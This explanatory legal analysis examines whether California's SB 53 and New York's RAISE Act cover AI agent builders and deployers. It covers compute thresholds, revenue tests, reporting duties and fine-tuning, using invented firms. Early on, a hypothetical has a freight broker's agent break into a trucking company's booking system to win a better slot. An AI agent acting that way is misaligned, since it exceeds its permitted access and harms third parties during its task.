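# Whether California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reach companies deploying AI agents

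## What do the two laws require, and of whom?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) put duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. These companies must publish certain facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state, and the biggest companies must also publish a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

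Many companies rent an AI model instead of training one, then connect it to their email or bank account and let it act. A model that can act in this way is called an AI agent, and it can do kinds of damage that a chatbot cannot. Neither law puts a duty on a company simply because it builds or runs an agent. The duties that the two laws place on private companies apply only to "frontier developers", roughly companies that have trained a very large model. Several apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

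### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or move money. To make an agent, engineers surround the model with ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task, written instructions and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a payment system. The model responds with a request in an agreed text format, for example to open a page or pay an invoice. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the running record and sends the record back to the model for the next request. This loop can go on for hundreds of steps. The company that writes the scaffold decides what the agent can access and when a person must approve a step. It often has no copy of the model and pays to use it over the internet, while the model stays on its developer's servers.

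Three invented companies will serve as the example from here on.

- **Larkfield Models** is the model developer. It trained a model big enough to count under both laws and took in $2 billion last year, so it is a large frontier developer.
- **Tiller Agents** is the agent builder, a firm of forty people in San Francisco. It rents Larkfield's model and has written a scaffold that haggles with trucking companies by email, books trucks and pays the bills.
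- **Dorsey Freight** is the agent deployer, a shipping broker in Buffalo, New York. It subscribes to Tiller's product and has given the agent access to its mailbox and a payment account.

Suppose Dorsey's agent breaks into a trucking company's booking system to get a better slot. Dorsey gave the agent the job, Tiller gave it the tools, and Larkfield made the model that generated the plan to break in. Only Larkfield has duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Whether those duties cover this break-in is a harder question, which depends on how the two laws define catastrophic risk and a reportable incident.

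### Two meanings of "deploy"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as giving an outside party access to it "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The RAISE Act's definition is identical in the bill text on the New York State Senate's website. Larkfield therefore deploys its model on the day it lets Tiller connect to it, although in ordinary speech Dorsey is the company "deploying an agent". Neither act uses the term "AI agent". The definition comes closest to mentioning a scaffold in the phrase "combination with other software", which fairly describes what Tiller does after connecting.

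Both definitions of deployment exclude access that Larkfield gives others mainly for help developing or evaluating the model. Larkfield therefore does not deploy the model by giving an outside laboratory access to test it.

Deploying a frontier model creates a duty only for a company that is already a frontier developer. The transparency rule, for instance, applies when a frontier developer is about to deploy a model, so it does not reach a company that has trained no frontier model. Deployment therefore creates no duty for Tiller, even though Tiller arguably meets the literal definition of deploying by making a frontier model available to a third party when Dorsey uses the product. Dorsey does not deploy the model even on that reading, because it uses the agent for its own shipments and makes the model available to nobody.

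People who read about the laws second-hand may misunderstand which companies they cover. A manager at Dorsey could easily think a headline about new rules for companies that "deploy frontier AI in New York" is about Dorsey, when it is about Larkfield.

### Which New York text is current

Much of what is online about the RAISE Act describes a version that never took effect. New York enacted that version in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote it to align with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the article enacted in December and replaced it. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

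The current law is Article 44-B of the General Business Law. Its index page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), carries the revision date April 3, 2026. Readers can quickly tell the versions apart by § 1422, which covers reporting in the current article but penalties in the December text. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), on a legal research site, still displays the December version, including a $10 million cap that no longer applies. The codified sections on transparency, reporting, penalties and registration have the same wording as the 2026 bill.

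### The duties

Each state's attorney general can seek its act's main civil penalty in court. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California, while in New York it is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

| Duty | Who bears it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | Main penalty |
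| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | Every frontier developer | Before or at the time of deploying a new or substantially modified model | Main penalty for large developers, none for the rest |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | Same as above | Main penalty |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (in New York, one the state office agrees to) | Main penalty |
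| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours. Both: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Main penalty for large developers, none for the rest |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | At all times | Main penalty for large developers, none for the rest |
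| Make no such statement about following its own framework | Large frontier developers | At all times | Main penalty |
| Register (New York only) | Large frontier developers | By January 1, 2027; renew every two years, or sooner after certain changes | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees |

The framework is the document in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Both acts require the developer to publish its framework and comply with it. New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is slightly more demanding. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. Nobody yet knows whether a court would treat the two wordings differently.

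The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include this in the longer "system card" or "model card" that most already publish. The intended uses and restrictions are the useful part for Tiller, because they show whether Larkfield expects anyone to let its model handle payments. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

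"Internal use" in the fourth row means the developer's use of its own models, such as Larkfield's engineers using the model to write code for the next one. Dorsey's use of the agent within its own company does not count, so Larkfield owes no quarterly summary about it.

The two incident deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that learns enough to form that belief at noon on a Monday must report to New York by noon on Thursday. If it also counts as having discovered the incident that Monday, its California report is due 15 days later, on a Tuesday. The 24-hour rule applies when an incident poses an imminent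 risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then alert an appropriate authority, which may be the police and need not be the office that collects the reports.

Those offices are the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and, in New York, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Both must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, so Tiller or Dorsey could voluntarily send one in. The offices must review reports from frontier developers, but reviewing anyone else's is optional.

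Both states' bans on false statements exempt any statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Registration in New York

Unlike California, New York requires large frontier developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its significant owners (for a privately held company, anyone with 5% or more) and three contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the facts in the statement change materially. The state divides the scheme's cost among the large developers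 and publishes a list of those that have filed.

The office in charge is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register.

The registration section's $1,000-a-day penalty probably doesn't apply to a company like Dorsey, because it is for lacking a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The wording still leaves some doubt. The penalty applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current filing. Dorsey is a person in the legal sense, and in everyday English it operates an agent that runs on Larkfield's model. The act defines "large frontier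 developer" but not "large frontier model", which looks like a drafting slip. DIGIT can make rules under the act and could settle the point in one sentence.

Dorsey's location has one effect, which is on Larkfield. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. If a broker in Buffalo runs its shipments on Larkfield's model, there is good reason to think the model is operating partly in New York, even if Larkfield has no office in the state. SB 53 has no such clause.

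### Penalties and who can sue

Both states apply their main penalty to the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation was. Causing harm is not one of the four failures, so if Larkfield's model contributes to a disaster but Larkfield has followed its framework and filed its reports on time, neither act provides for a fine.

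In California only the attorney general can bring the suit. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can sue, but nothing in the act creates a private right of action, so private parties cannot sue over a breach. The trucking company whose system the agent broke into therefore cannot sue Larkfield for missing a reporting deadline. It may still have claims under older law, such as negligence, because both acts leave those claims intact. Under the New York clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), the act's duties add to those in other laws.

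The New York penalty section also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. Larkfield could blame Tiller's scaffold or Dorsey's decision to hand over a payment account. This argument would help Larkfield little in a suit under the RAISE Act, which would concern a missing report or a broken commitment, and Tiller has no part in either. It is more likely to matter in a negligence case.

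DIGIT, not the attorney general, imposes the $1,000 daily penalty for failing to register or to correct false information, and it must first give notice and hold a hearing. A full year without a filing would cost $365,000 plus the unpaid fees, which is not much for a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general might be able to add the main penalty, because a disclosure statement is arguably a document that the act requires the company to transmit, and the daily penalty is expressly "in addition to" any other. No court has ruled on this yet.

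On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, whose remit extends beyond the RAISE Act. The unit will also look at data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, according to James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists investigating potential harms among the unit's tasks. The unit could still contact Tiller and Dorsey about another law, even though they have nothing to file under the RAISE Act.

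The penalty sections of both acts apply only to a *large* frontier developer, so developers below the revenue threshold have duties that those sections don't enforce. If Larkfield had taken in $300 million last year and had no richer affiliates, it would still be a frontier developer and would still have to publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But if it kept quiet about an incident, neither attorney general could seek the main penalty. The New York registration penalty would not apply either, because Larkfield would have no duty to register. An agent builder that rented its model from such a company would rely largely on the company's willingness to report.

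California has one sanction that applies to frontier developers of every size. SB 53 added a chapter to the state's Labor Code that bars them from silencing or punishing employees who disclose a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue and recover attorney's fees. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. An engineer at the smaller Larkfield who told the attorney general about a concealed incident would have this protection. An engineer at Tiller who reported the same incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because Tiller is not a frontier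 developer. New York's Article 44-B has no whistleblower section.

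## Which companies count as frontier developers?

Under four definitions, each building on the one before, Larkfield has duties under both acts and Tiller has none. The two states word these definitions almost identically.

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trained on broad data and designed to produce general rather than specialized output, and that people can adapt to many different tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, so a system Dorsey trained on freight records solely to predict trucking prices would not qualify, however much computing went into it. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

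A frontier developer is a person (in law, this includes a company) who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use enough computing for it to qualify. Larkfield therefore became a frontier developer when it began its first big training run, months before it had a product to sell. The definition has no end date, so on its wording, a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and then stopped training models is still a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

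Revenue matters only at this last step, where it sorts companies that have trained a frontier model. Other companies do not count as frontier developers, whatever their revenue.

| Company | Trained a frontier model? | Last year's revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Yes | $2 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Larkfield, if it earned less | Yes | $300 million | Frontier developer |
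| Tiller | No | $20 million | Neither |
| Dorsey, if it became a giant | No | $5 billion | Neither |

JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, tells companies to check the thresholds in the same order, computing first and revenue second. It gives a result for a company that meets both thresholds, only the computing threshold, or neither, but not for one like the giant Dorsey, which meets only the revenue threshold and has no duties. The think tank Brookings describes SB 53 as applying to frontier models and also to companies with revenues over $500 million, which a manager at Dorsey could easily misread as covering the company. An analysis for the California Legislature described an earlier draft more clearly, saying that the bill "only applies to AI companies that have trained a model" of the required size.

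### Counting the operations

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, engineers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, and software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate of the arithmetic:

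training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). The formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4% below the 10^26 threshold. With 500 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model.

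The smaller model may still cross the threshold, because both acts count the computing for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to work with tools, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. If Larkfield uses more than 4 × 10^24 operations on such later training, the 400-billion-parameter model becomes a frontier model too. Later training by another company, such as Tiller, raises separate questions.

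A developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reached. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the model family of the same name, uses this method to check the models against the European Union's AI Act. One short trial used 8 chips for 900 seconds. Each chip had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and reached 30% of it, for a total of 4.86 × 10^18 operations.

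The last factor is easy to get wrong. For the large Thomson model, replacing a flat 30% with rates measured on a smaller model multiplied the total by about 2.2. This made no legal difference because the model was trained with 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the American threshold of 10^26. For a model close to that threshold, a change of that size could determine whether the acts apply.

Neither act prescribes a method for counting operations, and neither requires a transparency report to state the number. Developers in effect work out for themselves whether they count as frontier developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same weakness in three jurisdictions, including the EU, whose rules all rely on self-reported figures with no independent technical way to check them.

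A small company is unlikely to become a frontier developer by accident. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a developer trying to escape notice by spreading its training over many small clusters would need $3.8 billion of hardware to reach 10^26 operations. The paper presents this as a way to evade SB 53. It could only conceal the training, not exempt the developer, because the law's definition counts all the operations used in training, wherever the chips are.

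### Running an agent is not training

Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computing. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so it takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. Agents use a lot of it, because the scaffold keeps sending the growing record back to the model. If Tiller's customers together put 100 trillion tokens (10^14) through Larkfield's 500-billion-parameter model in a year, that would take 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^14 = 10^26 operations, as much as the training threshold. None of it would count toward the threshold, because the acts define a frontier model by the computing used to train it.

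Giving the agent a memory does not change this. If the scaffold saves notes about a trucking company and shows them to the model a week later, the notes become part of the model's input and leave its parameters unchanged.

The boundary between training and inference is less clear within a developer's own training. During reinforcement learning, a model may run as an agent on thousands of practice tasks before the developer adjusts it. The better reading is that these runs count, even though an engineer would call them inference, because the acts expressly include computing for reinforcement learning.

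Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects to relying on training thresholds alone, because an agent's abilities depend on its scaffold as much as on its model, and extra computing at the time of use (inference) can make up for less training. Ansari found that none of the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules addresses inference. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't address it either. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. If so, Tiller could build a very capable agent on a model trained with a hundredth of the threshold number of operations.

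Those two figures are illustrations rather than experimental results, so they don't show how often the substitution works. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first filter.

### Which models are over the line?

No official list of covered companies exists yet. Neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement of its registration portal names any, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New York's list of registered developers will be the first, and it will include only large developers. For now, the best evidence is outside estimates, mainly from the research institute Epoch AI.

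| Model | Estimated training operations | Confidence | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | Not stated | Over |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Over |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Uncertain |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 5.2 × 10^25 | High, but made before training ended | Probably under |
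| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | Under |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from a summary page where Epoch AI calls the model's training run the largest known. The other figures date from mid-2025, and developers have since released several newer generations of models.

When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates the computing used to train a model from its test scores. When it tried this method on models whose computing it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used this method for GPT-4.5, and multiplying that estimate by 2.2 gives 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was likely. It does not use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

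Public figures for 2026 models are even less certain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's largest training runs at about 3 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, however, finds that computing for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Applied to Grok 4, released in July 2025, that rate gives about 2.5 × 10^27 by mid-2026, about eight times the first figure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models. Still, both 2026 figures are well over 10^26, so the largest new models from the leading companies are very probably frontier models, even if outsiders cannot say how much computing each one used.

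Brookings disagrees, saying that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs and that no current model meets it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, one of its more precise ones, is more than four times the threshold. Brookings also counts five to eight companies as covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but a company is covered only if it has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

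The count is plausible. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the largest frontier developers. All five published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). This suggests they expect some law to cover them, though not necessarily SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

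The number of covered models will grow faster than the number of companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

A covered company can also sell models that are not covered. Developers often offer a small, cheap version of their main model, which suits agent builders because agents call the model often. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below even 10^25. Developers can make such a model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If Tiller switched to a distilled "Larkfield Mini" that was under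 the compute threshold, Larkfield would owe no transparency report on the Mini and would not have to report incidents involving only that model. California encourages such incident reports but does not require them.

The answer might differ if Larkfield made the Mini by trimming its large model. Trimming arguably modifies an existing model, so the compute used to train the large model would count toward the total.

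### Open-weight models

Tiller does not have to rent a model, because some developers publish model weights that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model, since the acts count letting others copy a frontier model as deploying it. Whether the acts cover these models depends on whether they are big enough to qualify as frontier models.

OpenRouter's *The Open Weight Models that Matter* (2026) listed GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, MiniMax M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 as the highest-scoring open-weight models in June 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Larkfield's model. But it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of its network, and the formula counts only the parameters in that part. There are 49 billion of these per token, according to the web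 article *DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, MiniMax M2.7* (2026). Training on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, DeepSeek would have needed about 340 trillion tokens.

Larger open-weight models have come out since. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. If it was trained on 40 trillion tokens, it would have needed to use about 417 billion parameters per token, or 15% of its total, to exceed the compute threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 3% of its parameters per token. Kimi K3 is therefore probably under the threshold too, though the 40 trillion figure is a guess and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning.

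If Tiller builds on such a model, and the model's developer has never started training a bigger one, no company in the chain has a duty under either act, even if the agent causes a disaster. Open-weight models can be capable. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best one on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, scored where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The California Legislature anticipated this problem, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

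### The $500 million test

Gross revenue is income from sales before costs, so a laboratory with $800 million in sales is over the threshold even if it lost $3 billion. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that raised $5 billion but sold only $50 million of services is under the threshold. Sales unrelated to AI also count.

Affiliates' revenue also counts. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, and anyone under the same control, directly or through other companies. If a carmaker with $50 billion in sales owns a small laboratory that trains a frontier model, the laboratory is a large frontier developer even if it has never sold anything. Without this rule, a rich company could avoid the heavier duties by putting its training in a subsidiary with no sales.

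Neither act defines control. A parent that owns all the shares clearly has it, but a cloud company that owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips is a harder case. New York's registration will reveal some of the facts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that a privately held developer must also list anyone who held 5% or more in the past five years. For a publicly traded owner, the threshold is 50%. But a laboratory that believes it has no rich affiliates will not register, so the state may never see its list of owners.

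Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer can move in or out of the "large" group each January. Revenue in 2026 determines its status throughout 2027. New York's first deadline, for registration, is January 1, 2027, the first day that 2026 revenue counts. A developer with revenue near $500 million will therefore have to decide whether to register before it has closed its books.

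### When a frontier developer buys an agent company

Suppose Larkfield buys Tiller and keeps it as a separate company. Tiller is now an affiliate, so its revenue counts toward Larkfield's total. But Larkfield's training does not count as Tiller's, because the definition of a frontier developer covers the person who trained the model and does not mention affiliates. Since only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer, Tiller is neither, and it still has no duties of its own.

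New York's attorney general could counter that Larkfield and Tiller are now one group and that this group trained the model, but the argument looks weak. It would rely on the RAISE Act's definition of "person", which includes a "group of persons acting in concert" in the bill text from the New York State Senate, while SB 53's chapter on frontier developers does not define the word. New York's phrase fits two companies that train a model together, and Tiller joined after training ended. The act would also have little need to define "affiliate" if every corporate family were a single person.

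Buying Tiller could still change Larkfield's duties. Before the purchase, Larkfield deployed its model by giving Tiller access. Now Tiller may no longer be a third party, and its experiments with the model may count as Larkfield's internal use. Larkfield would then have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from those experiments in its quarterly summaries. This is uncertain because neither act defines "third party" or "internal use". If Larkfield instead merged Tiller into itself, a single company would have trained the model and built the agent, and that company would have all of Larkfield's duties.

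It can matter more if Tiller buys the laboratory instead. Suppose Tiller's annual revenue has grown to $400 million and it buys the smaller version of Larkfield, which has annual revenue of $300 million. Their combined revenue is $700 million, so Larkfield becomes a large frontier developer and must publish a framework, while Tiller still has no duties. The timing of this change is less clear. If the deal closes in June 2027, the relevant revenue is from 2026, when the two were not yet affiliates, and neither act specifies whether to combine the two companies' revenue for that year.

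Tiller could also buy only the model, not the company that trained it. It would then own a frontier model without having trained one, and on the literal wording it would not be a frontier developer.

### New York's limits

The RAISE Act requires a link between the model and New York, so whether it applies doesn't depend on where the developer is located or where the harm occurs. If Larkfield built a separate model for European customers and kept it entirely out of New York, the act would not apply to that model. Larkfield would have the same duty to report a critical safety incident involving the model Dorsey uses in Buffalo even if the harm occurred in Texas.

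Open weights could greatly extend this rule's reach. A foreign developer might publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company in Buffalo might download them. The model would then be operating in New York, even if the developer had no office or customers there and didn't know the company existed. As worded, the act would apply, although the state might struggle to enforce it.

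MultiState suggests that the territorial limit could help protect the act from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states may burden interstate trade. New York could argue that it regulates only models present in the state. The limit probably excludes few models, because almost any widely sold model will have a user in New York.

The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. California's SB 53 has no university exemption. The New York act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to researchers. It appears to exclude government agencies too, because its definition of "person" lists private parties and then "any other nongovernmental organization".

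New York's exemption is narrow. It would cover a Cornell research group that trained a frontier model to study it, but not a university in another state or a company that the researchers founded to sell the model. If Cornell's purchasing office used Tiller's agent to order supplies, that would not be research on AI models, but the office would not need the exemption because using an agent does not make Cornell a frontier developer.

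## Can an agent builder become a frontier developer by modifying a model?

An agent builder that uses more than 10^26 operations of its own to train someone else's model becomes a frontier developer under both acts. Few builders could afford that. A builder that uses fewer becomes one only if the original developer's operations count toward its total. The wording is open to dispute, but the better reading is that they do not count.

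### What modifying a model involves

So far, Tiller has used Larkfield's model without modifying it. Tiller could change the model's parameters to make it better at negotiating freight prices. With fine-tuning, Tiller would collect a few thousand email exchanges in which experienced brokers got a good price, and train the model to write similar messages. With reinforcement learning, Tiller would have the model work through practice shipments and reward it for booking trucks cheaply and on time.

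If the model attempts 50,000 practice shipments at 50,000 tokens each, it will use 2.5 × 10^9 tokens. For each token, running Larkfield's 500-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter, and training it on the results takes about six, so the total is 8 × 5 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^9 = 10^22 operations. A modern AI chip running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 2.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the job would take about 4,100 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $12,000. Reaching 10^26 operations at the same price would cost about $120 million, six times Tiller's yearly revenue.

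### Two clauses that pull apart

The definition of a frontier model adds up the computing over the model's history. In the California Legislature's text, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for fine-tuning and any other significant change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But the definition of a frontier developer concerns one person's computing. It covers someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model if "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The New York State Senate's text contains the same two clauses.

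On a broad reading, the developer definition counts operations the same way as the model definition, which includes the original training run. All the operations used to train and modify a model would then count toward the total of a company that modifies it. On a narrow reading, only Tiller's own operations count, because it never used the computing that Larkfield paid for.

| Case | Operations by the original developer | Operations by the builder | Builder's status, broad reading | Builder's status, narrow reading |
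|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tuning of a very large model | 3 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| Heavy training of a model below the threshold | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| Training that passes the threshold by itself | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

Light tuning adds one operation for every 30,000 that the original developer used. Under the broad reading, Tiller would become a frontier developer by spending $12,000 on this tuning. It would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, although its revenue is too low for the main penalty to apply. A bank with $5 billion in revenue that did the same tuning to teach a model to answer questions about mortgages would become a *large* frontier developer. The bank would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and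 register in New York.

The narrow reading has a weakness when training is heavy. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company used more than 10^26, so neither is a frontier developer on account of that model. The same would be true if Larkfield had trained only its 400-billion-parameter model, with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and Tiller then added 5 × 10^24. The total would pass the threshold, but a customer's work would not make Larkfield a frontier developer.

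Two companies could deliberately exploit this by having one train a model to just under the threshold and the other continue the training. New York could treat them as a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase that fits such a plan much better than it fits Larkfield's purchase of Tiller. SB 53 lacks that phrase, so California's attorney general would have a harder case.

A builder can also pass the threshold over several rounds of training. If Tiller put 3 × 10^25 operations into the same model every quarter, its own total would reach 1.2 × 10^26 in the fourth. The rounds add up because the text counts "any subsequent" training of a preceding model. If Tiller instead started each round from a different company's model, the rounds would probably not add up, because the definition of a developer ties the computing to a particular frontier model. Once a company qualifies, it keeps its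 obligations for that model even if it later uses less computing, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*.

### Which reading is better?

The words "the person has used" favor the narrow reading. If all the original computing counted toward the test for a company that modified a frontier model, anyone who had finished training a frontier model would pass automatically, and those words would add nothing. The broad reading explains only "intends to use," which could cover unfinished training runs, when the developer has only a plan to use enough computing.

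The strongest support for the broad reading is the phrase "a preceding foundation model", which does not require that the same company made the earlier model. But the phrase equally describes a developer improving its own model, as the large laboratories routinely do. The clause also refers to "the developer" in the singular, which suggests that one company did both the original run and the later training. Neither act separately defines "developer".

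The purpose of SB 53 supports the same conclusion. One of its findings is that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's main targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". It also lists changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including the removal of foundation models below the computing threshold. It would be odd if a bill narrowed in this way reached a forty-person firm that spent $12,000 on training. SB 53 also has no separate threshold for fine-tuned models, although the legislature had an example in SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, which set one at 3 × 10^25 operations.

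The broad reading also faces a practical objection. Developers need not publish how many operations they used to train a model, so a builder often could not tell whether it would become a frontier developer by tuning that model. Under the narrow reading, the builder would need only its own records to determine this.

Legal commentary focuses more on how to add up the computing than on whose computing it is. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes later modifications "applied to the model" but does not specify who must have applied them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to "cumulative compute", as Nelson Mullins does, and another law firm, Baker Botts, counts computing used to "train, modify, or fine-tune" a model. All of these sources describe when a model qualifies, and none assigns the original developer's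 operations to a later modifier, although a builder could read any of them as support for the broad view.

Davis Wright Tremaine addresses the question more directly. On the New York act, the firm says an organization using frontier models should check whether "its current training" exceeds the threshold or is meant to, which is the narrow test. It also excludes companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. That list doesn't mention fine-tuning, so the firm has not quite ruled out the broad reading.

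No court appears to have decided the question in California, and New York's act is not yet in force. A builder that lightly tunes a rented model can reasonably treat itself as outside both laws. A builder that plans to add 3 × 10^25 operations to a model near the threshold has more reason to get legal advice, because a state could argue that otherwise no one would be responsible for the resulting model.

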